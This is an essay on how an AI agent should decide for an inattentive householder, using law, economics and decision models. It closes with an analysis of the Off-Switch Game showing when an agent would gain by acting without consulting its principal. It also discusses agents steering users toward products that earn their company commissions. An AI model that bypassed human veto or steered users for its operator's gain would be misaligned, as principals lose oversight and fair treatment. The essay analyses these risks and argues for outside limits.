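Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, avoid much of this by ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. The rule leaves some pairs of options unranked, but an economist can refine it by discarding choices made in error. In one of Bernheim's examples, a woman picks a yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. It holds pears, and if she had looked, she would have taken the red box of apples. Her choice of the yellow box is therefore not evidence of whether she prefers pears to apples.

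An agent using this rule could discard every renewal that the householder never read, which would often leave no choices from which to rank the two tariffs. They would also stay unranked if she had made informed choices that conflicted. Thoma counts leaving them unranked as a strength, because the ranking is then no more precise than the person's own attitudes.

Sugden thinks that even this version can mistake a difference in wording for an error. In one experiment, Bernheim and two colleagues described the same investment either by its final payout or by its rate of return. When people who did not understand compound interest valued the two descriptions differently, the researchers treated the payout description as correct. Sugden replies that neither description is more correct. An agent has a similar choice between telling the householder her yearly savings and telling her the price per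 unit at each hour. She might well find the yearly figure easier to use, but that does not make her reaction to it her true preference.

### Keeping her options open

Sugden's own proposal does not require anyone to have coherent preferences. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. He compares this to advising a 30-year-old on a pension. The adviser can say that a larger pension is better without knowing whether the client will spend it on a world cruise, nursing care or a home for stray dogs.

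He does allow some correction of errors, if the person accepts that she makes them. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print when renewing insurance, so they could welcome a rule that makes the important clauses prominent. He doubts that car buyers would agree that they ignore fuel costs, so he rejects the argument that fuel-economy rules give them what they really want. By the same test, the agent can act on the householder's admission that she never opens renewal notices, but it can't treat her dislike of night-time washing as an error unless she sees it that way.

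Sugden writes about markets and public policy, so applying his criterion to a household agent extends it. The criterion gives clear advice when one set of options contains another. A tariff that she can leave at any time is better than the same tariff with a one-year lock-in. The criterion does not rank the flat tariff against the time-of-use tariff, because power is cheaper in the evening on the flat tariff and cheaper at night on the time-of-use tariff, so neither set of options contains the other.

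More options may also be of little use to someone who struggles to choose among them. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique of Sugden's criterion, calls it a step in the right direction but insufficient. In another critique, Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo argue that people also value feeling competent and in control. Sugden answers that a person can pursue that feeling through the options she has, for example by taking a more interesting job for less pay. This answer fits someone with a job offer better than it fits someone who has received six tariffs and an unfamiliar list of prices.

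### Acting as a good assistant would

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its role instead of trying to match the user's preferences. For simple tasks such as buying groceries, people usually know how to trade quality against cost, so learning their preferences works well enough. But a general assistant also faces choices where the user has no ranking of the options. A good assistant then admits that it doesn't know which option is better, helps her make an informed choice and doesn't push her towards either. It also doesn't assume that a preference she showed in one setting applies in another.

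A thoughtful human assistant might behave this way, but somebody has to decide what the norms are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide them collectively and do not offer a definitive list. The agent also cannot stay neutral at the deadline, when one contract or the other will take effect.

Under all four approaches, the agent would accept the cheaper of two otherwise identical flat tariffs. The approaches lead to different choices when the agent has to weigh money against convenience for someone who has not done so herself.

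| Approach | Before the deadline | If she gives no clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct her mistakes (Thaler and Sunstein) | Estimate what she would choose with full attention and information | Switch if she would probably give up less than £100 a year to avoid night-time washing |
| Follow only consistent choices (Bernheim and Rangel) | Look for choices that she made while understanding the options | Make no claim about which is better, so the flat tariff renews |
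| Keep options open (Sugden) | Find versions of both tariffs that she can leave, and show her | Take the contract that is easier to leave |
| Be a good assistant (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Explain both and help her think about her routine, without favouring either | Use a separate rule, because neutrality does not supply one |

The good assistant's approach suits her best while there is still time to talk to her. Sugden's approach adds a sensible fallback, because someone who hasn't formed a preference yet has more reason than most people to want to be able to back out.

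### Can agents help people form preferences?

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested whether shopping agents can help people who don't know enough to say what they want. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking which depth she prefers won't help until she learns why it matters.

Saracay and colleagues divide a product's features into three kinds: those shoppers can state a preference about as soon as someone asks, such as price; those they need to see examples of first; and those they need explained, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric. The division varies from person to person. In a study of 25 people choosing a sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75%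 of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as success, so these figures don't show whether people would have given the same answer a week later.

Their benchmark, CoShop, uses 300 simulated shoppers based on real records of clothing purchases and of film and book ratings. Each shopper has a target item, the last thing the real person bought or rated highly. She starts out aware of only a few of the features that matter, on average about 4 out of 37 in the clothing test. The agent talks to her for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. She then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then. The agent succeeds if she picks the target.

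None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any category, and the best score for books was 20%. Searching was not the main problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help her develop them. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question, and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for some features. All five models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do.

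In the conversations, the agents asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. When they described examples, they often repeated what the shopper had already asked for and left out features she had not considered. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask her to confirm something she had already said, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. No model got shoppers to form more than 54% of their possible preferences. Even when the target was among the five recommendations, shoppers sometimes passed over it because they didn't know enough to tell it from the others.

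As a crude fix, the researchers replaced one small model's descriptions of items with complete ones, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Giving two models shoppers' past ratings brought no significant benefit. The householder's agent may therefore help her more by explaining what a day on the new tariff would involve than by reading more of her records.

However, CoShop does not test how shoppers construct preferences in Slovic's sense. Every shopper has a fixed target that the researchers already know, and the agent helps her uncover it. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, adds niche preferences that a user is unlikely to have unprompted, but its designers choose those too. Neither benchmark's scores could show that an agent had talked a shopper into wanting something else.

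### Is helping her decide a way of deciding for her?

An agent that explains an electricity tariff to a customer has to choose what to mention and where to begin. She may come to want the new tariff if the agent opens with the £150 she could save, but may not if it opens with the washing machine running at midnight. Slovic describes the same worry in medicine, citing the philosopher MacLean, who argued that doctors help construct patients' preferences when they inform them. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but had no simple rules for how.

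A trial can also influence what a person comes to prefer. A month of night-time washing would show the householder what it is like, but she might get used to it in the process. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps to create it.

Limiting an agent to rational persuasion rules out obvious tricks, but the agent can still steer a person using only good reasons if the order of two true sentences can change what she wants. The philosophers Hausman and Welch, whose argument Infante and colleagues discuss, try to draw the line at rational persuasion because they think that giving someone reasons respects her control over her choices, while exploiting her psychological weaknesses reduces it.

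If the agent leaves a customer with no settled preference alone, she is still influenced by the supplier, which set the default and wrote the renewal notice with its own interests in mind. This justifies helping her, but not every kind of help. Franklin and colleagues suggest looking at people's preferences about how their preferences change. Most people are happy to change their minds when they learn something, but would object to being influenced in a way they could not detect. The agent should therefore be able to tell her how it presented the choice and why, without giving her reason to feel tricked.

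It can also check how far her answer depends on how the question is worded. It might ask her once to choose a tariff and once to name a price, or begin one explanation with the saving and another with the inconvenience. If she says £40 one time and turns down £100 the next, it can show her both answers and ask which she stands by. Slovic and two colleagues recommended a similarly open approach to surveys on what people would pay to protect the environment. They wanted survey designers to work as "architects" helping people build a defensible view, rather than "archaeologists" digging for an existing one.

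Matching answers would not prove that the view is her own, because an agent that leans the same way in every version could get the same answer each time. But if her answers conflict and she can't resolve the conflict, any tariff the agent picks is the agent's choice. The agent should tell her so while she can still reverse it.

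## What the law requires of those who decide for others

Relatives, guardians and trustees often have to decide for someone whose wishes they don't know. Legislators and judges have written rules on how hard these decision-makers must look for the person's wishes and what they must do if there are none to find. Many of the rules concern people who can no longer decide for themselves, which is an important difference from a householder who can decide but hasn't opened her post.

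### Expectations first, then interests

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for her. American states can base their law on a model statute, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, whose section 114 lists the agent's duties. In the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, three of these duties apply whatever the document provides. The agent must:

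1. do what the principal reasonably expects, as far as her expectations are "actually known" to the agent, and serve her best interest where they are not;
2. act in good faith;
3. stay within the authority that the document grants.

The agent's duty to stay within the authority the document grants limits the duty to follow the principal's known wishes. An agent who knows that the principal wanted to help her grandson buy a car still can't give him her money unless the document expressly allows gifts. The duty of good faith requires honesty but not competence. The agent also owes duties of loyalty, care and record-keeping, but the principal can change or remove those in the document.

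Linda Whitton, a law professor and the Act's lead drafter, explains the first duty in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (Whitton, 2013). The principal doesn't have to write down her expectations, and an agent can learn them informally. In Whitton's example, Douglas names his wife as his agent and his eldest son as her successor. Douglas and his wife have made financial decisions together for years, so she knows what he would expect. The son has no such history, and his parents have kept from him how much they gave each of their children. Faced with the same decision, the wife would follow Douglas's expectations, but the son might have to act in his father's best interest instead, even though Douglas's wishes are the same.

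"Actually known" therefore covers only expectations the agent has learned of, not those the agent could have discovered but didn't. The wording does not by itself require the son to search his father's papers. It also seems to exclude predictions. If 70% of similar people would want something, the agent knows a fact about those people but can only guess about this person. Another version of the provision, reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, has "known" without "actually", which leaves more room to argue about what an agent should have realised.

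Whitton and her colleague Lawrence Frolik would expect more of guardians, whom courts appoint for people who have lost capacity. Under their proposed rule, a guardian would follow wishes that are "actually known or ascertainable", and so would have to look for them. They also found that substituted judgment, the standard for relatives of unconscious patients, gradually becomes the best-interests standard. They describe four levels, and a decision-maker moves down only when the evidence for the level above runs out.

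| Level | What the decision rests on | What that could be for the energy tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Strict substituted judgment | Specific directions or expressed wishes | She once wrote that she would never pay by the hour |
| Expanded substituted judgment | Her general statements, actions, values and preferences | She has often paid extra to avoid fuss |
| Expanded best interest | Benefits and burdens to her, the views of people who know her, and effects on others that a reasonable person in her position would consider | The saving, the late washing, and a child who sleeps next to the machine |
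| Strict best interest | No information about what she would want | The lower expected bill |

The third level's concern for other people dates back to at least 1816, when an English court increased the allowance of an incapacitated person's niece. The court reasoned that someone in the incapacitated person's position would prefer this to the embarrassment of having a poor relation.

An AI agent could most easily go wrong at the second level. Ten years of automatic renewals reveal very little about what a person wants, as the Medicare evidence showed, so they shouldn't move a decision from the third level to the second, even though they look like "actions".

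### The English procedure for best interests

England and Wales have a procedure where section 114 has an order of priority. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* applies when a person can't make a particular decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Anyone deciding for her must act in her best interests, which the Act does not define. Section 4 instead lists what the decision-maker has to do:

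1. Avoid basing the decision merely on her age or appearance, or on unjustified assumptions about her condition or behaviour.
2. Consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when, in case the decision can wait for her.
3. Involve her as fully as is reasonably practicable, and help her to take part.
4. Consider her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would influence her, and anything else she would take into account. Written statements from when she had capacity deserve particular attention.
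5. Consult the people she has named, her carers, others interested in her welfare, and anyone with formal authority to act for her, where this is practicable and appropriate.

At the fourth step the decision-maker must consider whatever is "reasonably ascertainable", which goes further than "actually known". These findings are not decisive, because no factor on the list has priority over another, according to the official explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The notes sensibly don't require consultation about whether to watch television, but they do require it for a significant decision that isn't urgent, and for a series of minor decisions that become significant together. An agent that makes fifty small purchases a month could easily overlook that last case.

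The principles in section 1 of the Act restrict all of this. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. An unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks capacity. Before acting for her, the decision-maker must consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the purpose as effectively. For the tariff, the less restrictive option could be a time-of-use contract without the one-year lock-in.

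The explanatory notes describe best interests as an objective test and distinguish it from substituted judgment. The UK Supreme Court brought the two closer in *Aintree v James* (2013). David James was gravely ill in intensive care and lacked capacity, and the hospital asked for a declaration that it could lawfully withhold certain treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. Lady Hale held that applying the test means considering matters "from the patient's point of view". The patient's wishes were an important part of his best interests, though they would not always prevail, because even a patient with full capacity can't insist on whatever treatment he likes. She disagreed with the suggestion in the Court of Appeal that the test was what a reasonable patient would think. The Supreme Court still upheld the Court of Appeal's decision in the hospital's favour, because James's condition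 had deteriorated by the time of that decision.

An agent that followed this reading would have to consider what the saving and the inconvenience of a switch meant to this householder, as far as it could find out. It could not defend the switch by showing that most sensible households would make it.

### When there are no wishes to reconstruct

Substituted judgment means deciding as the patient would have. Relatives who apply it predict the patient's wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time, and some patients never had a view to predict.

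Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia, had a profound intellectual disability, could not speak, and had lived in state institutions for more than fifty years. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court in Massachusetts approved a decision not to give him chemotherapy. It applied substituted judgment, which meant asking what he would choose if he were competent but took his actual incompetence into account. Most people with his illness would have accepted treatment, but the court reasoned that he might choose differently because he would not understand why strangers were causing him pain.

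The outcome may well have been humane, but Saikewicz had never made such a choice. The court had to imagine a competent man who knew that he was incompetent, and nobody could check what that man would choose. In effect, the judges weighed Saikewicz's suffering against some extra months of life and attributed the decision to him.

The New Jersey Supreme Court was more candid in *In re Conroy* (1985). Claire Conroy was an 84-year-old nursing-home resident with severe dementia, and her nephew wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube. The court set out three tests for patients in her position:

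- If there was clear evidence that the patient would have refused treatment, her wishes decided the matter.
- If there was only some trustworthy evidence, doctors could stop when the burdens of her continued life outweighed its benefits.
- If there was none, the burdens had to outweigh the benefits markedly, and her pain had to be so severe that treating her would be inhumane.

The court thought it "naive to pretend" that self-determination justified a decision when nobody could prove what the patient wanted. Its tests required a stronger case that the decision served her interests when the evidence of her wishes was weaker. The same principle would suit an AI agent considering a step that is hard to reverse.

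Many disability-rights advocates reject the best-interests standard as well. The committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argued in its first General Comment (2014) that governments should replace it with the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Best-interests decisions have allowed families, doctors and officials to impose their own idea of a good life on disabled people, for instance by placing them in institutions. People who do not speak also express themselves in other ways, such as relaxing with some carers or pulling away from certain rooms. On this view, those who knew Saikewicz should have started with how he reacted to people, needles and unfamiliar places, and treated these reactions as expressions of his will, even if they were hard to interpret.

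Critics answer that when there are few signs of what a person wants, an interpreter will fill the gaps with his own values, just as someone judging best interests would. The objection is serious, and renaming the standard doesn't remove it. But the committee's standard directs attention to how the person actually behaves, and an interpretation is easier to revise than a finding about what is good for someone. The standard helps less with a householder who has never considered whether she minds washing at night. She has no preference to interpret yet, but she can form one if the agent explains the choice.

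### When silence counts as consent

American judges often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its rules, silence can count as assent, but only if a reasonable person in that position would have objected, knowing how others would understand her silence. A principal can also ratify, or approve afterwards, something her agent did without authority, and she can do so through her conduct. Ratification generally does not bind her if she didn't know the material facts.

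Suppose the household's agent switches the tariff without authority and emails a confirmation. If the householder reads it and spends six months moving her washing to the cheap hours, a court could well decide that she has accepted the contract. She has not accepted it if she never reads the email. Similarly, a Medicare member who never knew that she could change plans has not agreed to the one she is in.

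An agent can't create consent by announcing that it will treat silence as a yes. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered his nephew £30 15s. for a horse by letter, adding that if he heard no more he would consider the horse his. The nephew did not reply, and the English court held that there was no contract. An agent that tells a householder "I will switch you on Friday unless you object" has the same problem if she doesn't reply. The agent would have authority if she had agreed earlier to let it proceed this way.

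An agent can also infer what it may do from silence over a longer period. If it renews someone's insurance three years running, and she sees each renewal and doesn't object, it can reasonably believe she allows this. Her silence doesn't show that she likes the policy or that the agent may buy a different one. Judges who find consent in silence are often deciding who should bear a loss, and they want to protect outsiders who relied on what the principal appeared to accept. An energy supplier might deserve that protection even if the householder never wanted the tariff.

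#### Trustees who receive no instructions

Trustees hold and invest property for beneficiaries, some of whom may be small children or not yet born, so trustees are used to working without instructions. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, another model statute for American states, they must invest as a prudent investor would, given the trust's purposes and circumstances. They judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, normally diversify, and consider the beneficiaries' income needs and other resources. Most of this depends on the beneficiaries' circumstances, which a trustee can find out without knowing their tastes.

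Trustees should not let their own opinions influence their decisions. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), union-appointed trustees of the British mineworkers' pension scheme opposed an investment plan unless it cut back foreign holdings and excluded energy companies that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled that they had to put their own views aside and serve the beneficiaries' best interests, which would normally be financial. He allowed that in an unusual case, where all the beneficiaries were adults with strict moral objections to something such as alcohol, they might not benefit from higher returns earned from it.

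In 2006 Congress made a rule for workers who never choose how to invest their 401(k) pensions. An employer can put such a worker's money into an approved type of default fund, such as one that moves from shares to bonds as she nears retirement. The law then treats her as if she had made the choice, provided she received notice beforehand and each year and can move her money elsewhere. The employer must still select and monitor the fund prudently.

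Since so many people stay with any default, that choice is a legal fiction. The law's conditions for it are still a useful model for an AI agent, because they protect someone who never reads the notice. She gets an option that suits most people her age, and she can leave it later.

### A principal who could decide for herself

The householder in the tariff example has capacity. Under the English Act, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Failing to open an envelope does not meet that test. The Act's best-interests powers therefore do not allow anyone to switch her tariff, including the agent or a sister who believes the new contract is better for her.

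Of the six explanations for the householder's silence, only serious illness might trigger those powers. Inattention, indifference and unawareness of the option do not. An agent that said it was acting in an inattentive person's best interests would be claiming a power that the law reserves for decisions about people who can't choose.

A power of attorney is a closer comparison because its authority comes from the principal's decision to appoint someone. Under the American model statute, an agent can generally begin at once, while the principal is still capable, and in England an attorney for property can also act before the principal loses capacity. It is easier to justify a representative falling back on the principal's best interest when she chose to have one. How far the comparison goes depends on what she agreed to when she set up her AI agent. A person who signs a power of attorney after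 talking to a lawyer has made a more deliberate grant of authority than one who pressed "accept" on a page of terms.

Agency law also assumes that agent and principal can talk to each other. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent must interpret the principal's words and conduct reasonably, make reasonable efforts to give her facts she would want, and in some circumstances ask for clarification. Kolt also points out that frequent questions reduce the value of delegating. But relying on the agent's own estimate of her best interest is most defensible when the agent can't reach her. If it can reach her easily, she is a better source than that estimate.

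Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational systems that present themselves as trusted advisers should meet the standards of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act loyally and carefully for another. He recognises that such a system might threaten its user's autonomy by overruling her for her own good, for example by refusing to recommend a vape. He argues that it should warn her instead, and refuse only in egregious cases, such as illegal or highly unethical acts. The English rule on unwise decisions supports him. His approach helps less when the principal is silent, because she has expressed no wish that could restrain the agent.

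### Companies with an interest in the decision

Most family members who hold a power of attorney have some conflict of interest, and section 114 allows this if they act with care and for the principal's benefit. An AI agent's conflicts are harder for its principal to see. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, but buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn of the lower price.

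When the principal is silent, the company has even more room to favor its own interests, because it has no price limit to satisfy. Suppose the company that runs a household's agent earns a commission whenever a customer moves to a time-of-use tariff. The agent itself estimated the 80% chance that the householder can shift her electricity use. The expected gain disappears at 40%, so a small bias in the estimate might not change the decision, but a large one could, and the householder would have no figure of her own to compare it with.

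Genasci Smith and colleagues, in their August 2026 brief from Stanford, give Amazon's shopping agents as a real case. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether its advertising relationships affect the recommendations. The brief proposes that Congress make developers and deployers fiduciaries when their agents act with a user's delegated authority, starting in sectors such as health and finance. They would have at least four obligations:

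- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
- to stop agents from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- to use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- to get her affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions.

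The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues think new legislation or regulation is necessary. Under the common law, an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, and users don't control the companies that way.

The first obligation, disclosure, does little for a silent principal, since someone who doesn't read renewal notices won't read disclosures either. The brief concedes that disclosure works only for people with the time, attention and skill to evaluate it. The ban on steering would protect silent principals whether or not they were paying attention. The consent rule would help them most, because silence would never count as consent, but how much it helped would depend on which actions Congress counted as high-stakes. The brief rejects requiring approval for every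 action, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

#### Doubts about agency law

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), Christina Lee argues that developers act as "shadow principals" whose influence on what an agent does is persistent and extensive, though incomplete, and hard for users to see. She thinks agency law has no adequate way to deal with such a party, but she would adapt its tools rather than abandon them.

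Her argument applies to more than commissions. How a developer trains an agent also affects what the agent treats as a sensible choice when it knows nothing about the user. A company could disclose every fee it receives and still run an agent that moves every customer who states no preference to the same tariff.

Kolt's doubts are about enforcement. A human agent may behave well because she wants her bonus or fears a lawsuit, but software has no such motives. An AI agent is also hard to monitor when it works very fast and nobody can interpret how it reached its decisions. Kolt adds that turning the duty of loyalty into something software can follow is, on some level, the problem of aligning AI with human goals. He concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including clearer liability and ways to make their activity visible.

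The Stanford proposal partly addresses this problem, since companies do respond to penalties, but monitoring remains a weakness. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users will rarely notice a breach and will usually lose only small sums. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency.

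#### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June. The Stanford brief still describes it as a draft, but Warner had already introduced it formally. According to the official U.S. Senate record, it became S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 and went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

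The bill would let people appoint AI agents to act for them on large online platforms, and providers would have to register those agents with the FTC. The June draft prohibits an agent from acting in any way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user" or causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm. The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of its actions for the user. Users could not waive these duties, even by consenting to different terms. Section 114, by contrast, lets a principal waive the duty of loyalty, which makes sense when the agent is a relative she trusts but less sense when it is provided by a company whose terms she hasn't read.

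*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, described the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. The duties in the June draft do not use that phrase. They mostly prohibit bad conduct and omit section 114's second step, which sets an agent's aim when it knows of no expectations. An agent that let a poor tariff renew every year might comply, unless someone could show that a prudent person would have acted.

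The draft's rule on self-dealing also has a gap. It forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but it defines such an agent as software. Read literally, it may not cover commissions, which go to the company. A court or the FTC would probably read the rule more broadly, and the duties to avoid foreseeable harm and respect expectations could cover the same conduct, but clearer wording would help.

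The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine identifies two larger omissions in the bill, which does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who pays when an agent acts without authorisation. Both questions matter to a householder whose agent agrees to a contract she never discussed.

### The tariff under section 114

If section 114 governed the household's agent, the agent would first have to check its authority. The householder may have connected it to her accounts so that it could pay bills on time. Permission to pay bills does not obviously include the much larger power to sign a one-year contract with a different way of charging. If the agent lacks that power, the expected gain of £100 is irrelevant, and it can only tell her about the offer.

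If she did give the agent authority over energy contracts, it would then look for expectations that it actually knows she has. This test is awkward to apply to software because, as Kolt notes, nobody has settled how to determine what an AI agent knows. An agent with access to her email could be said to know everything in it or only what it has retrieved. The English standard of what is reasonably ascertainable fits better, because an agent can search ten years of messages in seconds, while relatives can't read them all before every decision. The agent should still keep to records that she would expect it to use, because reading her private letters to choose a tariff could go against her expectations.

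A written request that the agent keep bills down would favour switching, and a complaint about a noisy machine at night would count against it. Both are general statements, so they belong to Whitton's second level and leave some doubt.

If the search finds nothing, the agent acts in her best interest. The expected saving counts in favour of switching. The one-year commitment, the trouble of moving the washing, and a one-in-five chance of paying £100 more count against it, and that last risk would matter a good deal to someone with no savings. On the wording of section 114, an agent with the necessary authority could reasonably switch her, and would not be in breach merely because the new tariff turned out to cost more.

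But this householder can answer questions, and a principal would want to know about a year's commitment, so the agent should ask her to choose before relying on its own view of her interests. If she is in hospital and due home in two weeks, the English approach suggests waiting. The delay costs her about £4 of the expected saving, provided the old tariff lets her leave and the offer stays open. If the agent eventually switches her tariff because it judges this to be in her interests, it should record that reason so that nobody later mistakes the contract for her own choice.

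## Choosing whether to ask, wait or act

An agent with a guess about what its principal wants can act on the guess, ask her, or wait until it knows more. If it acts, the guess may be wrong. If it asks, it takes up her time and she may not answer. If it waits, she goes longer without any improvement it could have made. The agent can compare these drawbacks once it has rough estimates of a few quantities.

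### Comparing the expected losses

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *a* the chance that the principal answers a question, and *c* the cost of asking, which is mostly the value of her attention. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. If the agent asks first and falls back on its guess when she doesn't reply, the expected loss is

*c* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*L*.

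Asking is therefore better than acting at once when

*a*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

The left-hand side is the expected harm from the mistakes that asking would prevent. It is small if the agent is nearly sure of its guess, if a mistake would do little harm, or if the principal rarely replies.

For the energy tariff, the agent guesses that the household can move enough of its electricity use into the cheap hours, with *p* = 0.8 and *L* = £100. Suppose that reading and answering a message costs the householder £3 in time and annoyance, and that either her answer or a month of smart-meter readings would settle whether the guess is right. Waiting for the readings carries an 80% chance of missing one month's saving of £12.50, so it costs £10 on average.

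| What the agent does | Expected loss if she has a 50% chance of answering | Expected loss if she has a 10% chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Switches now | £20 | £20 |
| Asks, and switches if she doesn't reply | £13 | £21 |
| Waits a month for the meter readings | £10 | £10 |
| Asks, and waits if she doesn't reply | £8 | £12 |

The best first step changes from asking to waiting as she becomes less likely to answer. The worst option, which the table omits, is letting the flat tariff renew for the whole year. Its expected loss is £120, because it gives up a saving of £150 in four cases out of five.

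The agent should compare asking with the best thing it could do without asking. In this case the best alternative is to wait, which costs £10, so a question that costs £3 is worth sending only if the chance that she answers is above 30%. If the offer expired tonight and the agent could not wait, the question would be worth sending at any chance above 15%.

Waiting looks good in this example partly because of the assumption that the readings settle everything. They might not show whether the householder would mind the change. If the agent still had a 10% chance of making a £100 mistake after a month, waiting would cost £20, the same as switching now. An agent should wait only when it expects to learn something in the meantime, and it would learn almost nothing from another automatic renewal.

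### A veto that the principal may not use

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a similar choice as a problem of keeping machines under human control, focusing on when a robot would have reason to let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but the robot is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting her, which is worth *U* to her, where *U* may be negative. It can shut itself down, which is worth zero. Or it can tell her its plan and let her allow it or switch the robot off.

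If she judges correctly, she allows the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Consulting her is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Acting without her is worth E[*U*], which can't be higher, because her veto removes only the bad outcomes. A robot that thinks its plan might turn out well or badly therefore gains by leaving the off switch working.

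For the tariff, *U* has an 80% chance of being £150 and a 20% chance of being −£100. Switching without consulting the householder is worth £100 on average, and switching only if she doesn't veto it is worth £120. The £20 difference is the expected loss shown in the table above for switching now.

This argument works only if her decision depends on whether the plan is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if she pressed the switch at random, the robot would never do better by consulting her than by choosing the better of acting and shutting down. Much the same is true of a principal who isn't paying attention, since her silence doesn't depend on *U*.

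The original game does not include silence, but it is easy to add. Suppose that the principal considers the agent's proposal with probability *a* and otherwise does nothing. The agent has to decide beforehand how it will treat her silence:

- if silence counts as permission, the proposal is worth *a*E[max(*U*, 0)] + (1 − *a*)E[*U*];
- if silence counts as refusal, it is worth only *a*E[max(*U*, 0)].

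| Chance that she considers the proposal | Value if silence counts as permission | Value if silence counts as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £120 | £120 |
| 50% | £110 | £60 |
| 10% | £102 | £12 |
| 0% | £100 | £0 |

The right to veto an action doesn't protect people who never use it. If the householder never reads her messages, an agent that announces the switch and goes ahead leaves her no better off than one that switches without telling her. Companies could still describe the announcement as human oversight, because she was free to object.

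Treating silence as refusal protects an inattentive person from bad changes but also denies her good ones. Treating it as permission instead changes the expected outcome by (1 − *a*)E[*U*], so permission is better on average when the action's expected value is positive and worse when it is negative.

A small chance of severe harm can make the expected value of acting negative even if the agent is almost certainly right. Suppose that the agent finds what looks like a duplicate insurance policy. Cancelling it would save the householder £150, but there is a 1% chance that she would instead have to pay for a £20,000 repair. The expected value of cancelling is 0.99 × £150 − 0.01 × £20,000, or −£51.50. If the agent asks her first, suppose there is a 10% chance that she considers the proposal and decides correctly. The expected value is then −£31.50 if the agent treats silence as permission and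 £14.85 if it treats silence as refusal.

That conclusion depends on the 1% estimate. If the true chance were 0.5%, cancelling would have an expected value of about £49, and the agent would do better to treat silence as permission. An agent can't reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk using one household's paperwork, but it can tell that a mistaken refusal costs £150, while a mistaken cancellation costs £20,000 and can't be fixed by buying the cover after the damage. When the harm is large and irreversible and its probability is this uncertain, the agent should treat silence as refusal.

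The agent can also treat silence as "not yet" instead of a final no, and return to the question when it knows more. In the tariff example, waiting for the meter readings is worth £110 (£120 from a fully informed choice, minus the £10 cost of the delay), compared with £100 for switching at once. So the agent should wait, even though switching at once has a positive expected value. Waiting matters more with a one-year contract, because signing commits the person before the agent has learned more.

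#### Why the agent should not set its own limits

If silence counts as refusal and the householder has a 10% chance of looking, consulting her is worth £12 and acting without asking her is worth £100. An agent that only maximised her expected benefit would act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar problem with people who make mistakes. A robot that is confident about what a person needs, but doubts her judgment, has reason to act without her. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

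Acting without asking is sensible for a toddler but worrying for an adult who hasn't read her post. An agent would also decide not to ask if it overestimated its own accuracy or underestimated how often she reads its messages. For serious actions, the requirement to get an answer should therefore be a restriction on what the agent can do, such as a payment card that declines the transaction until she answers, rather than depend on the agent's own estimate of whether asking is worthwhile.

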